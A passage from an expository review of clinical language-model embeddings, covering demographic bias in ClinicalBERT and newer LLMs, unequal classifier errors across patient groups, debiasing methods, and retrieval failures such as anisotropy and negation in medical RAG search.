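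But men made up 56% of all the patients in the study's main group, so they were not overrepresented among those with hypertension. By billing code the condition was even slightly more common in women (42%) than in men (40%). (The paper's appendix gives these two figures the other way round, but only this order matches the overall rate.)

All seven significant topics leaned toward men, including mental illness, where most of the patients were women. The model therefore seems to have learned from the notes to associate men with almost any sentence about illness, not with hypertension in particular. The significance tests are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the 10,800 hypertension sentences are variations on a few templates.

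*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) reversed the test on Clinical BERT. The sentences named the patient's race and sex and left a blank for a word such as "agitated" or "refused". Of 32 significant differences between white men and other groups, 21 went in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the MIMIC-III notes. For example, "refused" appeared twice as often in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability when the sentence described a Black woman than when it described a white man. Soetan concludes that most of the bias comes from the model itself rather than its training data.

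The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The paper reports 32 significant results in one place and 17 in another. The frequencies also cover all the notes about a group, whereas a language model can link "Black" only to passages that mention race. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) reports that only 4.3% of a separate set of MIMIC-III discharge summaries mentioned race. Clinical BERT also learned from general text before it was trained on any notes.

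### Changing only the pronouns

Associations in the vectors matter more if they change a prediction. Sogancioglu and Kaya trained classifiers to recognize depression in MIMIC-III notes, using equal numbers of notes about men and women with and without the condition. They then copied 312 other notes and swapped the pronouns in each copy. The prediction differed between the original and the copy for 10 to 30 of the 312 notes, depending on the embedding and classifier.

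For each classifier, the researchers compared the share of depressed men it missed with the share of depressed women it missed, dividing the smaller share by the larger, so a ratio of 1 means the shares were equal. When they removed the pronouns from the training notes, the ratio for a support vector machine with Google News vectors fell from 0.90 to 0.36. Because the training notes no longer contained "she" or "he", the vectors alone determined how the classifier treated those words in the test notes, and these vectors associate depression more with women than with men. With a random forest, the ratio fell only from 0.91 to 0.88.

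With the support vector machine, the sex an embedding leaned toward always had fewer missed cases after this change. But the size of the direct bias score did not predict the size of the effect, so the score can suggest which group a classifier might favor, but not by how much.

### Unequal errors in 57 prediction tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test with their own model, using 57 tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital. The other 56 were to detect each of 28 diagnoses or groups of diagnoses, once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note only. They kept the BERT vectors frozen and passed them to a small neural network, together with the patient's age and three illness severity scores.

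They compared groups of patients in three ways. Of the patients who have the condition, the classifier finds TP and misses FN. Of those who don't, it correctly leaves TN unflagged and wrongly flags FP. *N* is the number of patients in the group.

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad\text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\qquad\text{share flagged}=\frac{TP+FP}{N}$$

The recall gap is one group's recall minus the other's, and the specificity gap is the same difference in specificity. The parity gap is the difference in the share of patients the classifier flags, correctly or not. The researchers gave most weight to the recall gap because they considered a missed diagnosis worse than a false alarm.

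The table shows how many of the 57 tasks had a significant gap and, in brackets, the share of those gaps that favored the named group. For ethnicity and insurance, each group is compared with whichever other group differed most from it. Medicare is public insurance mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid is public insurance for people with low incomes.

| Group | Recall gap | Parity gap | Specificity gap |
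|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 (62%) | 25 (36%) | 20 (80%) |
| English speakers | 7 (29%) | 17 (12%) | 9 (89%) |
| White patients | 4 (75%) | 22 (82%) | 12 (17%) |
| Black patients | 5 (20%) | 18 (72%) | 11 (18%) |
| Hispanic patients | 7 (0%) | 18 (0%) | 20 (100%) |
| Asian patients | 8 (62%) | 7 (100%) | 8 (50%) |
| Medicare patients | 33 (85%) | 51 (92%) | 48 (6%) |
| Medicaid patients | 20 (20%) | 31 (19%) | 30 (83%) |
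| Privately insured patients | 15 (7%) | 41 (2%) | 40 (98%) |

The best-known result, that the classifiers more often found true cases in men, is one of the least secure. With 57 tasks, about three would show a significant gap by chance. When Zhang and colleagues corrected for this, the number of recall gaps between men and women fell from 13 to 6, and most of the remaining six favored women. For Hispanic patients, all seven recall gaps remained, and all were unfavorable to them. For Medicare patients, the number of gaps rose from 33 to 35, with 83% in their favor. Such a correction can't add significant results, so the two analyses must have differed in another way, but the gaps by insurance are clearly too many to be due to chance.

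### Why a gap is not proof of biased vectors

Medicare patients had more of their true cases found, were flagged more often and had more false alarms. A classifier that treats everyone by the same standard produces this pattern when one group is sicker. Suppose it estimates risk perfectly and flags every patient whose risk is above 50%. Each of two invented groups has 200 patients, and each patient's risk is either 60% or 20%:

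| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 60% risk (all flagged) | 100 | 25 |
| Patients at 20% risk (none flagged) | 100 | 175 |
| True cases | 80 | 50 |
| True cases found | 60 (75%) | 15 (30%) |
| Patients flagged | 50% | 12.5% |
| Patients without the condition left alone | 67% | 93% |

The recall gap is 45 percentage points, even though two patients with the same risk always get the same result. Medicare patients are mostly older than the others and have more chronic disease, which probably explains much of their apparent advantage in recall. The gap can still harm the patients whose illness the classifier misses.

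Other causes are just as hard to exclude. The correct answers came from billing codes, which staff assign after discharge, perhaps less accurately for some groups. About 81% of the patients were white, so the classifiers had few examples from anyone else. Women may more often have several diseases at once, which makes each one harder to identify. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not try to separate these causes. To measure what the vectors contribute, they would have needed to train the same classifiers on other features, such as word counts, and compare the gaps.

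*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports that a classifier could identify a patient's sex from the embedding of a chest X-ray with an AUROC of 0.94, yet removing that information hardly changed disease detection. Performance differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, but race contributed only 0.0015. The method detects only simple, linear uses of a trait, and text may behave differently. Still, the study shows that finding race or sex in an embedding doesn't establish that a classifier relies on it. The same caution applies to *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, which aims to find race in embeddings of cancer reports.

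Different models can also favor different patient groups. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), three of four methods favored women and the fourth favored men, according to one measure of unequal errors on MIMIC-IV records.

### Attempts to remove the associations

Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training to try to make a patient's sex hard to predict from BERT's vectors. Ming and colleagues used the same method against subject shortcuts.

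| | Recall gaps | Parity gaps | Specificity gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13 | 25 | 20 |
| After | 9 | 25 | 20 |

A newly trained classifier could still predict sex from the new vectors, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.92 before. The same method applied to insurance left 34 recall gaps for Medicare patients, one more than before. The method brought little benefit, though it also barely changed accuracy on the tasks.

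Removing every trace of a patient's sex from a vector may also be the wrong goal, because a classifier that relies on the vector will then tend to flag men and women equally often. If a disease is more common in men, equal flagging means missing more men or wrongly flagging more women. Zhang and colleagues reject equal flagging as a general aim in medicine for this reason, as do Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024) in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*.

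Agmon and colleagues offer an experiment in support. They applied a method that finds a direction **g** (of length 1) separating masculine from feminine words and removes it from every vector:

$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{g}$$

After 35 rounds, each removing a new direction from the vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling masculine from feminine disease and drug names had fallen from 0.93 to 0.37. Predictions of patients' length of stay and return to intensive care got worse. The researchers conclude that sex is valuable clinical information and should stay in the vectors. That is probably right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The vectors had only 128 dimensions, so 35 rounds could remove more than a quarter of them, and with them much information unrelated to sex. The prediction models also received demographic data separately.

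Their own remedy, TeDi-BERT, keeps information about sex in the vectors. Clinical trials enrolled too few women for decades, but the share of women has risen. The researchers therefore trained a small BERT model on abstracts of clinical trials and used adversarial training to make the vectors of older abstracts (2010–2013) resemble those of newer ones (2016–2018). The method uses only the publication date, not the number of women in a trial.

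| Task | Patients | Ordinary training | TeDi-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to intensive care (AUROC, higher is better) | Women | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| | Men | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Length of stay (average error in days) | Women | 4.62 | 4.56 |
| | Men | 4.60 | 4.54 |

The improvement was equal for men and women, so the difference between them stayed the same. The most likely explanation is that newer trials generally reflect current medicine better. The improvement is still welcome, though it reduced the error by 0.06 days, which is less than an hour and a half. An earlier method from the same group did use the number of women, by giving more weight to trials that enrolled more of them. It worked for word2vec but not for BERT.

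Changing the labeled notes was more effective for pronouns. When Sogancioglu and Kaya trained on both the original notes and copies with the pronouns swapped, the ratio of missed cases rose to 0.97 with all four embeddings and a support vector machine, and the classifiers stayed about as accurate. The ratio improved less with a random forest, and it didn't improve when the random forest used Google News vectors. The method works because nurses and doctors refer to patients as "he" or "she". It would help less where sex shows in other ways, as in a patient's own writing, and it has no obvious equivalent for insurance.

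Another approach changes how much a prediction depends on the vectors without changing the vectors themselves. Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, combine clinical text with coded data and weight each source by its contribution to fairness. They report that this approach was more accurate and fairer than the methods they compared it with.

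### Current language models

Language models also exaggerate real differences between groups. When researchers asked GPT-4 to invent patients with rheumatoid arthritis, 97% were women, compared with about 66% of real patients. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a smaller open model, OLMo-7B. Of the multiple sclerosis patients it invented, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients.

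They then looked for the source inside the model. In one middle layer, they replaced part of the internal vector for the disease name with the corresponding vector for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male". When they at least doubled the vector's strength, every patient the model invented was a man. The vector from "prostate cancer" had the same effect, and it also turned "she" into "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about jobs such as nurse and secretary. The medically sound association between prostate cancer and men therefore seems to depend on the same internal representation of sex as the occupational stereotype, which would make it difficult to delete one and keep the other.

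Ahsan and Wallace studied how two versions of Google's Gemma 2 represent race. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into thousands of simpler features. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the share of patients classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller version and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller version and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the model's written explanations mentioned race.

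The result shows that the model's stated reasoning is a poor check for bias. Race alone may not have caused the change, because the feature also represents violence and prison, and strengthening it strengthens those as well. Switching the feature off reduced the share of Black patients in invented cases of cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%, compared with 64% when the researchers told the model to avoid stereotypes. Switching it off was much less reliable on realistic tasks with patients' notes.

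Tests of newer models usually change the patient's description and compare the answers. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) finds stable biases in four general-purpose models, but different ones in each. When the models were allowed to decline to name a patient's sex, they named one less often, but their diagnoses still differed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) varies the patient's race and sex in cases of acute pain and keeps every other word the same. It also tests versions that suggest the patient's identity only through a name, since explicit labels might make a model's answers more careful.

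Telling a model to be fair can make it add demographic details that were not in the question. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) reports that such an instruction raised the share of answers with these additions from 0.7% to 33.1%, with an increase in all 47 models tested. Most of the additions were harmless, but 2.4% of all responses under the instruction changed the answer, almost always to a wrong one.

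## Errors in searching records and medical evidence with embeddings

A classifier can learn to compensate for some errors in its input vectors, but a search program usually can't because it ranks passages directly by their cosine similarity to the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then writes an answer from the top-ranked passages, so a ranking error can cause an error in the answer.

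### The steps of a RAG search

Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, built a typical system at University Hospital Essen in Germany. It works in five steps:

1. Software splits each document into passages of at most 450 characters, preferably at a paragraph or line break. Neighboring passages overlap by up to 80 characters, so that text near a boundary keeps some of its context.
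2. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which a database stores.
3. When a user asks a question, the same model converts the question into a vector.
4. The database ranks the passages by cosine similarity to the question and returns the top three.
5. A language model receives the question with these three passages and writes the answer.

The language model receives only the three highest-ranked passages. Suppose a patient's record mentions a severe reaction to penicillin only once, in an old letter, and a doctor asks about drug allergies. If three routine passages about hay fever rank higher, the model won't receive the letter. A better language model wouldn't help, since nothing in its training covers this patient. The safest reply would be that the passages don't contain the answer. Arzideh and colleagues instructed their model to reply that way when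 necessary but didn't test whether it did.

Splitting a document can also change what a passage means. "The following were ruled out:" may end one passage, and the list of diseases may begin the next, which then reads like a list of diagnoses. Even short passages can contain a lot of irrelevant text. When the Essen system searched one patient's record, a second language model classified only about a quarter of the retrieved text as relevant to the question. If documents are left whole, many encoders process only the first 512 tokens.

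### When all passages look alike

Embeddings are anisotropic when their vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs of texts. If that average is 0.95, two unrelated notes look almost identical by this measure.

A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose every passage vector has length 1 and consists of a part **m** that all passages share and an individual part **e**ᵢ at right angles to it. If the shared part makes up 95% of the squared length, then

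$$\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j)=0.95+0.05\,\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)$$

Similarity scores range from 0.95 for passages with nothing in common to 1 for passages with identical content. This narrow range doesn't change the ranking by itself, but it makes the ranking more sensitive to irrelevant features that also affect similarity, such as a note's length or template. A shift of 0.03 would hardly matter on a scale from 0 to 1, but here it is more than half the difference between an unrelated passage and a perfect match.

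Mikkelsen (2026), in *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, tested how well embedding models find medical documents. The three collections held 500 documents each: dictated medical transcripts, published case reports, and notes that a language model had invented. Every query had one correct document. The score is the mean reciprocal rank,

$$\text{MRR@10}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

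where |*Q*| is the number of queries and rank is the position of the correct document. A query adds 0 if that document is not among the first ten. Ranks of 1, 2 and 20 for three queries give (1 + ½ + 0)/3 = 0.5.

For comparison, Mikkelsen included BM25, a standard keyword method that uses no embeddings. It scores a document *d* by adding up a value for each query word *t*:

$$\sum_{t}\text{idf}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

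Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |*d*| is the document's length and *L* is the average document length. The idf factor gives rare words more weight. The constants *k*₁ and *b*, set to 1.5 and 0.75 in this study, limit how much a document's score gains from repeating a word and from the document being long.

The table shows some of the results for short keyword queries on undivided documents. The average cosine is for the transcripts.

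| Method | Trained for search | Specialized in medicine | Average cosine | Transcripts | Case reports | Invented notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic-embed-text | Yes | No | 0.652 | 0.768 | 0.460 | 0.288 |
| BGE-base | Yes | No | 0.671 | 0.759 | 0.459 | 0.253 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Yes | No | 0.462 | 0.711 | 0.410 | 0.273 |
| BioLORD-2023 | Yes | Yes | 0.248 | 0.581 | 0.225 | 0.162 |
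| Phi-3-mini | No | No | 0.974 | 0.175 | 0.140 | 0.031 |
| BioBERT | No | Yes | 0.950 | 0.165 | 0.148 | 0.040 |
| ClinicalBERT | No | Yes | 0.905 | 0.129 | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| BM25 (keywords) | – | – | – | 0.694 | 0.881 | 0.266 |

The three models with an average cosine above 0.90 were almost useless for search. (The ClinicalBERT in the table is not the one by Alsentzer and colleagues. Mikkelsen used theirs by mistake in a follow-up test, where it did no better.) But a low average cosine isn't enough for good results, since BioLORD had by far the lowest and found fewer documents than BGE.

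### How much depends on the model

Mikkelsen tested 12 configurations of embedding models on the three collections, with two kinds of query and four ways of splitting documents. Together with six runs of BM25, this made 294 conditions. Across the embedding runs, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in scores, the collection for 25%, the kind of query for 19% and the way of splitting documents for only 0.2%. However, the test counted any passage from the correct document as a success, so it doesn't measure whether splitting made the passage with the answer harder to find.

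Mikkelsen concludes that the collection and the query together matter as much as the model. The exact shares depend on which models were tested, and the model's share would probably be smaller without the several that barely worked. The more useful finding is that the ranking changed with the collection. Nomic-embed-text led on transcripts, while BM25 beat every embedding model by a wide margin on case reports.

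The study's main weakness is its queries, which Mikkelsen built from the documents they were supposed to find. The full-sentence queries were usually a document's opening sentences, word for word. BM25 scored 0.999 with them on case reports, but that is little evidence of how well it would handle a question a doctor typed. For the keyword queries, software picked terms out of the document, often badly.

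In the follow-up test, GPT-4o reduced 100 documents per collection to a few fields, such as specialty and diagnosis, and wrote new queries from those fields alone. Scores rose by 0.350 for keyword queries and by 0.136 for full sentences, so poor keywords probably caused much of the original difference between the two kinds of query. The models ranked in a broadly similar order, which makes their ranking more trustworthy than their scores. But 500 documents are far fewer than a hospital holds, and none of the collections came from a hospital's own record system.

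### Training for search and training on medical text

BioBERT and BGE differ in both subject matter and training method, so comparing them doesn't show which difference is responsible. *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (Mikkelsen, 2026) therefore added models that allow closer comparisons. The study used 100 documents from each of the same three kinds of collection, with queries that GPT-4o wrote from summary fields.

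BERT-base, BioBERT and BGE-base have the same design. BERT-base, with neither medical nor search training, scored 0.250. BioBERT, which was trained further on biomedical papers, scored 0.398. BGE-base, which was trained to match queries with documents, scored 0.872. Medical text was associated with a gain of about 0.15 and search training with a gain of about 0.62. Khodadad and colleagues had found a similar gap between GTE and Clinical BERT. The models also differ in other ways, including the amount of training data, so the figures don't measure the effect of search training exactly.

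Mikkelsen traced the difference to the last layers of the network. Computed from each layer's vectors, BGE's score fell from 0.40 in the first layer to 0.11 in the fourth, but rose steeply over the final layers as the vectors spread out. The vectors in BERT-base and BioBERT stayed crowded together. This makes sense because search training calculates its loss from the final vectors.

A model trained for search can still perform poorly if its settings don't suit the text. E5-Mistral-7B, a model with strong results on general tests, scored 0.318 with the settings its developers recommend, which use the vector of the last token and include an instruction. It scored 0.663 when Mikkelsen averaged the vectors of all tokens and left out the instruction. Mikkelsen changed both settings at once, so the results don't show how much each change mattered.

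### Whitening

Whitening is meant to reduce anisotropy without retraining the model. It subtracts the average document vector, then rescales the remaining differences so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Subtraction alone can greatly change cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. Their average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1.

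The full transformation is

$$\mathbf{x}'=\frac{W(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}{\|W(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\|},\qquad W=U(\Lambda+\varepsilon I)^{-1/2}U^{\top}$$

where **μ** is the average document vector, *U* contains the directions in which the documents vary, and Λ contains the variance along each. *I* is the identity matrix, and the small constant ε prevents division by numbers close to zero. The program calculates **μ** and *W* from the documents and applies the same transformation to every query.

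Mikkelsen estimated the transformation from 80 documents at a time and tested it on the other 20, which gave these scores:

| Model | Trained for search | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | No | 0.250 | 0.449 |
| ClinicalBERT | No | 0.229 | 0.436 |
| BioBERT | No | 0.396 | 0.592 |
| BioMistral-7B | No | 0.424 | 0.585 |
| Phi-3-mini | No | 0.523 | 0.683 |
| E5-Mistral-7B (recommended settings) | Yes | 0.318 | 0.622 |
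| E5-Mistral-7B (averaged tokens) | Yes | 0.663 | 0.729 |
| BioLORD-2023 | Yes | 0.798 | 0.777 |
| MedCPT | Yes | 0.816 | 0.770 |
| BGE-base | Yes | 0.872 | 0.826 |

Whitening improved all the models without search training but made most of those with it slightly worse. Search training has probably already given the most weight to the directions that distinguish documents, and whitening then gives the same weight to directions that carry mostly noise. The exception is E5-Mistral, which was trained for search but, with the recommended settings, improved more than any other model. Whether a model was trained for search is therefore not a reliable way to predict whether whitening will help it.

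The size of the gains is also uncertain. The vectors have 768 to 4,096 numbers, but 80 documents can show variation in at most 79 directions. In the remaining directions, the result depends on ε. Changing ε moved some models' scores by as much as 0.75, and for several models it determined whether there was a gain or a loss. A hospital with many thousands of documents could estimate the transformation much more accurately.

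Even with these gains, whitened BioBERT performed far worse than BGE without whitening. Whitening is most useful for a hospital that can't easily replace its model, since it works on vectors already in the database.

### Why "no" barely moves a vector

"Evidence of tumor" and "no evidence of tumor" have opposite meanings but share three words. Suppose a program averages word vectors that all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Adding one word to a text of *n* different words then gives a cosine similarity of

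$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n+1}}=\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}}$$

between the old text and the new. That is 0.87 for the three-word phrase and 0.98 for a sentence of 20 words. The added word could be "no" or "the", and the result would be the same.

Modern encoders don't simply average words, so they could give "no" much more influence, but ordinary search training does little to encourage this. The wrong answers in a training batch are mostly about other subjects. When the query is about tumors, a model can reject a passage about asthma by its subject alone, whether or not the tumor passage contains "no". Words with opposite meanings get similar vectors for a related reason, since they fit the same contexts.

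*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MPNet, a widely used general model. The model's vector for "Global warming is real" was more similar to the vector for a contradiction, "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81), than to the vector for a sentence that agrees, "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

Such a mistake is sometimes harmless. If a doctor asks whether a scan showed a tumor, the search should return a passage that begins "no evidence of tumor", and the language model can process the "no". The mistake is more serious when a program has to find only patients who have a tumor, or when it looks for evidence against a claim.

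### Searching for evidence against a claim

In 2025, TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, included a task on finding medical evidence. Given a sentence from a medical answer, a system had to find up to three PubMed articles that supported it and up to three that contradicted it. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes GE HealthCare's entry.

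The organizers supplied no correct answers for development, so the team compared designs on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 abstracts with labeled claims. The test used 124 claims with supporting evidence and 64 with contradicting evidence. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, and "dense" means search by embeddings.

| Design | Supporting evidence | Contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.927 | 0.109 |
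| BM25 combined with dense search | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Dense search with 25 negated versions of the query | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Dense search with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25 with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

Sahoo and colleagues stress the contrast between the scores of 0.023 for a complex dense design and 0.750 for their final keyword-based one. They attribute the failure to embeddings that can't distinguish negated statements, but their own table shows that the filter made most of the difference. Dense search with the filter did slightly better on contradictions than BM25 with the filter, and BM25 without it scored only 0.109. The failed design also ranked its results by an elaborate formula, which the team suspects pushed genuine contradictions down the list.

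The filter keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 negation patterns, such as "no evidence of" or "absence of". A small language model then classifies whether each remaining sentence contradicts the claim. This is sensible for explicit negation, but it would miss "the drug increased mortality" as evidence against "the drug reduces mortality", because the first sentence contains no negation.

The team chose BM25 mainly because it was the better balanced of the two filtered designs and because a dense index of 30 million PubMed articles would have required too much memory and computing time. In the official evaluation, the system's F1 for contradictions was 8.57 out of 100, which was still the second-best result of any team. Human assessors accepted only 5% of its contradicting articles under the strict standard. The SciFact scores therefore poorly predicted how well the system would work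 on all of PubMed, where contradictions are much harder to find.

### Training on negated sentences

Another approach is to train the embedding model on negation. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 everyday sentences. The negated versions used different means, such as "not", "no", a prefix or an opposite word, and the hedged versions used expressions such as "probably". Contrastive training then moved each original sentence closer to its hedged versions and away from its negated ones.

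| Test | MPNet before | MPNet after |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking two documents correctly for two contrasting queries (%) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| Recognizing changes to biomedical statements (correlation × 100) | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| General search (score out of 100) | 43.1 | 35.8 |

In the first test, a program gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. MPNet did worse than guessing, presumably because it tended to rank the same document first for both queries. Training helped a great deal, but the model still failed on most pairs, and its score in general search fell by about a sixth.

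A model that learns to place sentences containing "probably" close to definite ones may also place "possible pneumonia" close to "pneumonia". This would help a doctor searching for every mention of the disease, but it could cause a program that selects confirmed cases to include suspected ones.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer embedding models vary in how well they handle changes in meaning. *Clinical Note Comparison and Data Retrieval Via Embedding Vectors* compares eight models on invented discharge summaries in English, Finnish and Swedish. The researchers deleted, altered or reworded content and measured how far each text's vector moved. On average, deletions and alterations moved the vectors further than rewording did. Qwen3-Embedding-8B made no errors about the direction of a change in meaning, whereas multilingual-E5-large made them in 13.8% of cases.

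The result is good evidence that vectors can reflect medical content, though the alterations weren't limited to negation. The researchers then used both models to search real records from Finnish vascular surgery. For one query, the retrieved information scored 3.25 out of 5 for sufficiency with Qwen and 3.17 with E5. For another, the scores were 2.25 and 1.15. Qwen, the model without directional errors, did better both times, but its results still lacked much of what the second query required.

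Public models' results also varied widely on the seven text-only tasks in *MedHEB*, which involve matching one medical text to another, such as a diagnosis to its treatment. The share of queries for which a model put the correct text first ranged from 7.9% for BLIP-2, which was built mainly for images with captions, to 64.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Embedding. The benchmark's own baseline reached 70.6%, but it had the advantage of being trained on data from most of the same sources. Each query had only one text marked as correct, so some apparent errors may be reasonable alternatives.

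### Fine-tuning on a hospital's own text

The Essen team further trained multilingual-E5-large on 400,000 of the hospital's reports and letters. A language model wrote five questions for each passage, and the embedding model learned to match questions with their passages. About 11 million pairs remained after filtering, and the team used 80% of them for training. A physician checked 200 of the pairs and found that in 18% the passage didn't contain the answer and another 6% had factual or medical errors.

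The table compares the original model with the fine-tuned one. Mean average precision is higher when the relevant passages are near the top of the first 100 results. BERTScore measures how similar the system's answer is to a reference answer. A language model judged ranking quality by whether relevant passages came before irrelevant ones.

| Search | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
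| 173,933 passages from many patients | Mean average precision | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 890 passages from many patients | Ranking quality | 0.685 | 0.779 |
| 890 passages from many patients | BERTScore of answers | 0.756 | 0.769 |
| One patient's passages | Ranking quality | 0.868 | 0.918 |
| One patient's passages | BERTScore of answers | 0.778 | 0.781 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped in the large search across patients but barely changed the answers about a single patient. Arzideh and colleagues suggest this is because a patient typically had fewer than 30 passages, so the original model already found the right one most of the time. Patients with long and complicated histories may benefit more because they have more text to search.

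The nearly equal BERTScores don't prove that the answers were equally correct. The researchers warn that such measures can miss a swap of "left" and "right" or a missing "no", because the rest of the answer still matches. The large gain also has limits. To find questions with several correct passages, the team looked for repeated questions, which favored general ones like "What is the diagnosis?" The same language model wrote the training and test questions, so part of the gain may come from learning that model's style. The study also didn't compare the fine-tuned model with keyword search.

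### Keyword search and reranking

Keyword search is good at finding exact names, codes and rare terms, but it can't match "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction" if a document contains only one of them. Embeddings have roughly the opposite strengths, which is the case for combining the two in a hybrid search. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each passage the score

$$\sum_{r}\frac{1}{k+\text{rank}_r}$$

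where the sum covers the ranked lists and *k* is a constant, often 60. A passage that is first by keywords and thirtieth by embeddings gets 1/61 + 1/90 = 0.028. A passage that is fifth in both lists gets 2/65 = 0.031 and moves ahead of it. Fusion thus rewards agreement between the lists and can push down a passage that only one method recognized.

Mikkelsen recommends considering hybrid search but didn't test it. In experiments by Sahoo and colleagues, adding dense search to BM25 raised the score for contradicting evidence from 0.109 to 0.385 and lowered the score for supporting evidence from 0.927 to 0.859. Whether hybrid search helps therefore depends on which kind of evidence the user wants.

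Reranking adds a second, slower check. A cross-encoder processes the question and each candidate passage together, so it can compare them word by word, which is impossible when a model has embedded the two separately. This should help with negation. When Truong and colleagues gave Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) a query and two documents together, it ranked the documents correctly for both contrasting queries 74% of the time, compared with 8% for MPNet, which embeds each text separately. Llama is also a far larger model, so processing the texts together explains only part of the gap.

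Scoring every pair of query and passage is slow, so a reranker normally scores only the top results of a faster search. Sahoo and colleagues, for example, reranked the top 100 BM25 results to find supporting articles. A reranker can move a passage from 80th place to first, but it can't recover one that the first search missed.

*Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* (Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on Chinese online consultations about cancer. Reranking alone gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. Adding rank fusion before it brought in irrelevant passages without further benefit. How the researchers organized the data mattered more than the search method. They could embed either the doctor's reply or the short title of the patient's question. They note that titles often express the main concern more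 directly than the longer text. The study judged answers partly by their similarity to what a doctor had written online, which is not the same as medical correctness.

### Testing on local records

General rankings of embedding models are an unreliable guide to medical search, as E5-Mistral's failure with its recommended settings shows. Mikkelsen advises hospitals to test candidate models on a sample of their own documents, using both keyword and full-sentence queries, and always to include BM25 in the tests. The advice is sound, since testing costs little compared with installing a system that can't find the right notes.

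Mikkelsen also suggests monitoring average cosine similarity, since models with averages above 0.85 consistently failed in the larger benchmark. A high average can serve as a quick warning, but a low one doesn't guarantee that a model works well. E5-Mistral averaged only 0.55 with its recommended settings and still did badly.

The questions in such a test should come from clinicians, because both of Mikkelsen's studies and the Essen study had to rely on questions generated by software. A hundred questions are enough to identify a model that doesn't work, but too few to choose between two good ones. If a model finds the right passage for 70 of them, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Some questions should depend on a "no" in the record. Others should have no answer in the record, to test whether the language model reports that the answer is missing or produces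 a false one from irrelevant passages.

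## How errors reach decision support and patients

Most errors in word vectors never affect a patient. For an error to do harm, four conditions have to hold:

1. The wrong association changes an output, such as a prediction, a ranked list or a summary.
2. Someone acts on the output, or fails to act because of it.
3. No check catches the mistake first.
4. The action or omission makes a difference to the patient.

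The expected number of harmed patients among *N* outputs is

$$N\,p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4$$

where each *p* is the probability of one condition, given that the earlier ones hold. Suppose a program writes 10,000 summaries and a search error makes 2% of them wrong. Doctors act on half of those 200, checks miss a fifth of the resulting 100 mistakes, and one in ten of the remaining 20 matters. Two patients come to harm. A better embedding model lowers only the first probability, and it may raise the third, since staff who seldom see a mistake may stop looking for one.

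*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) describes a similar path in five stages, from a fault in the data or design to an injury. Sebin and Sebin add that a correct output can also do harm. For example, a screening program that finds more true cases may refer more patients than specialists can see, so everyone waits longer.

### Three routes to a patient

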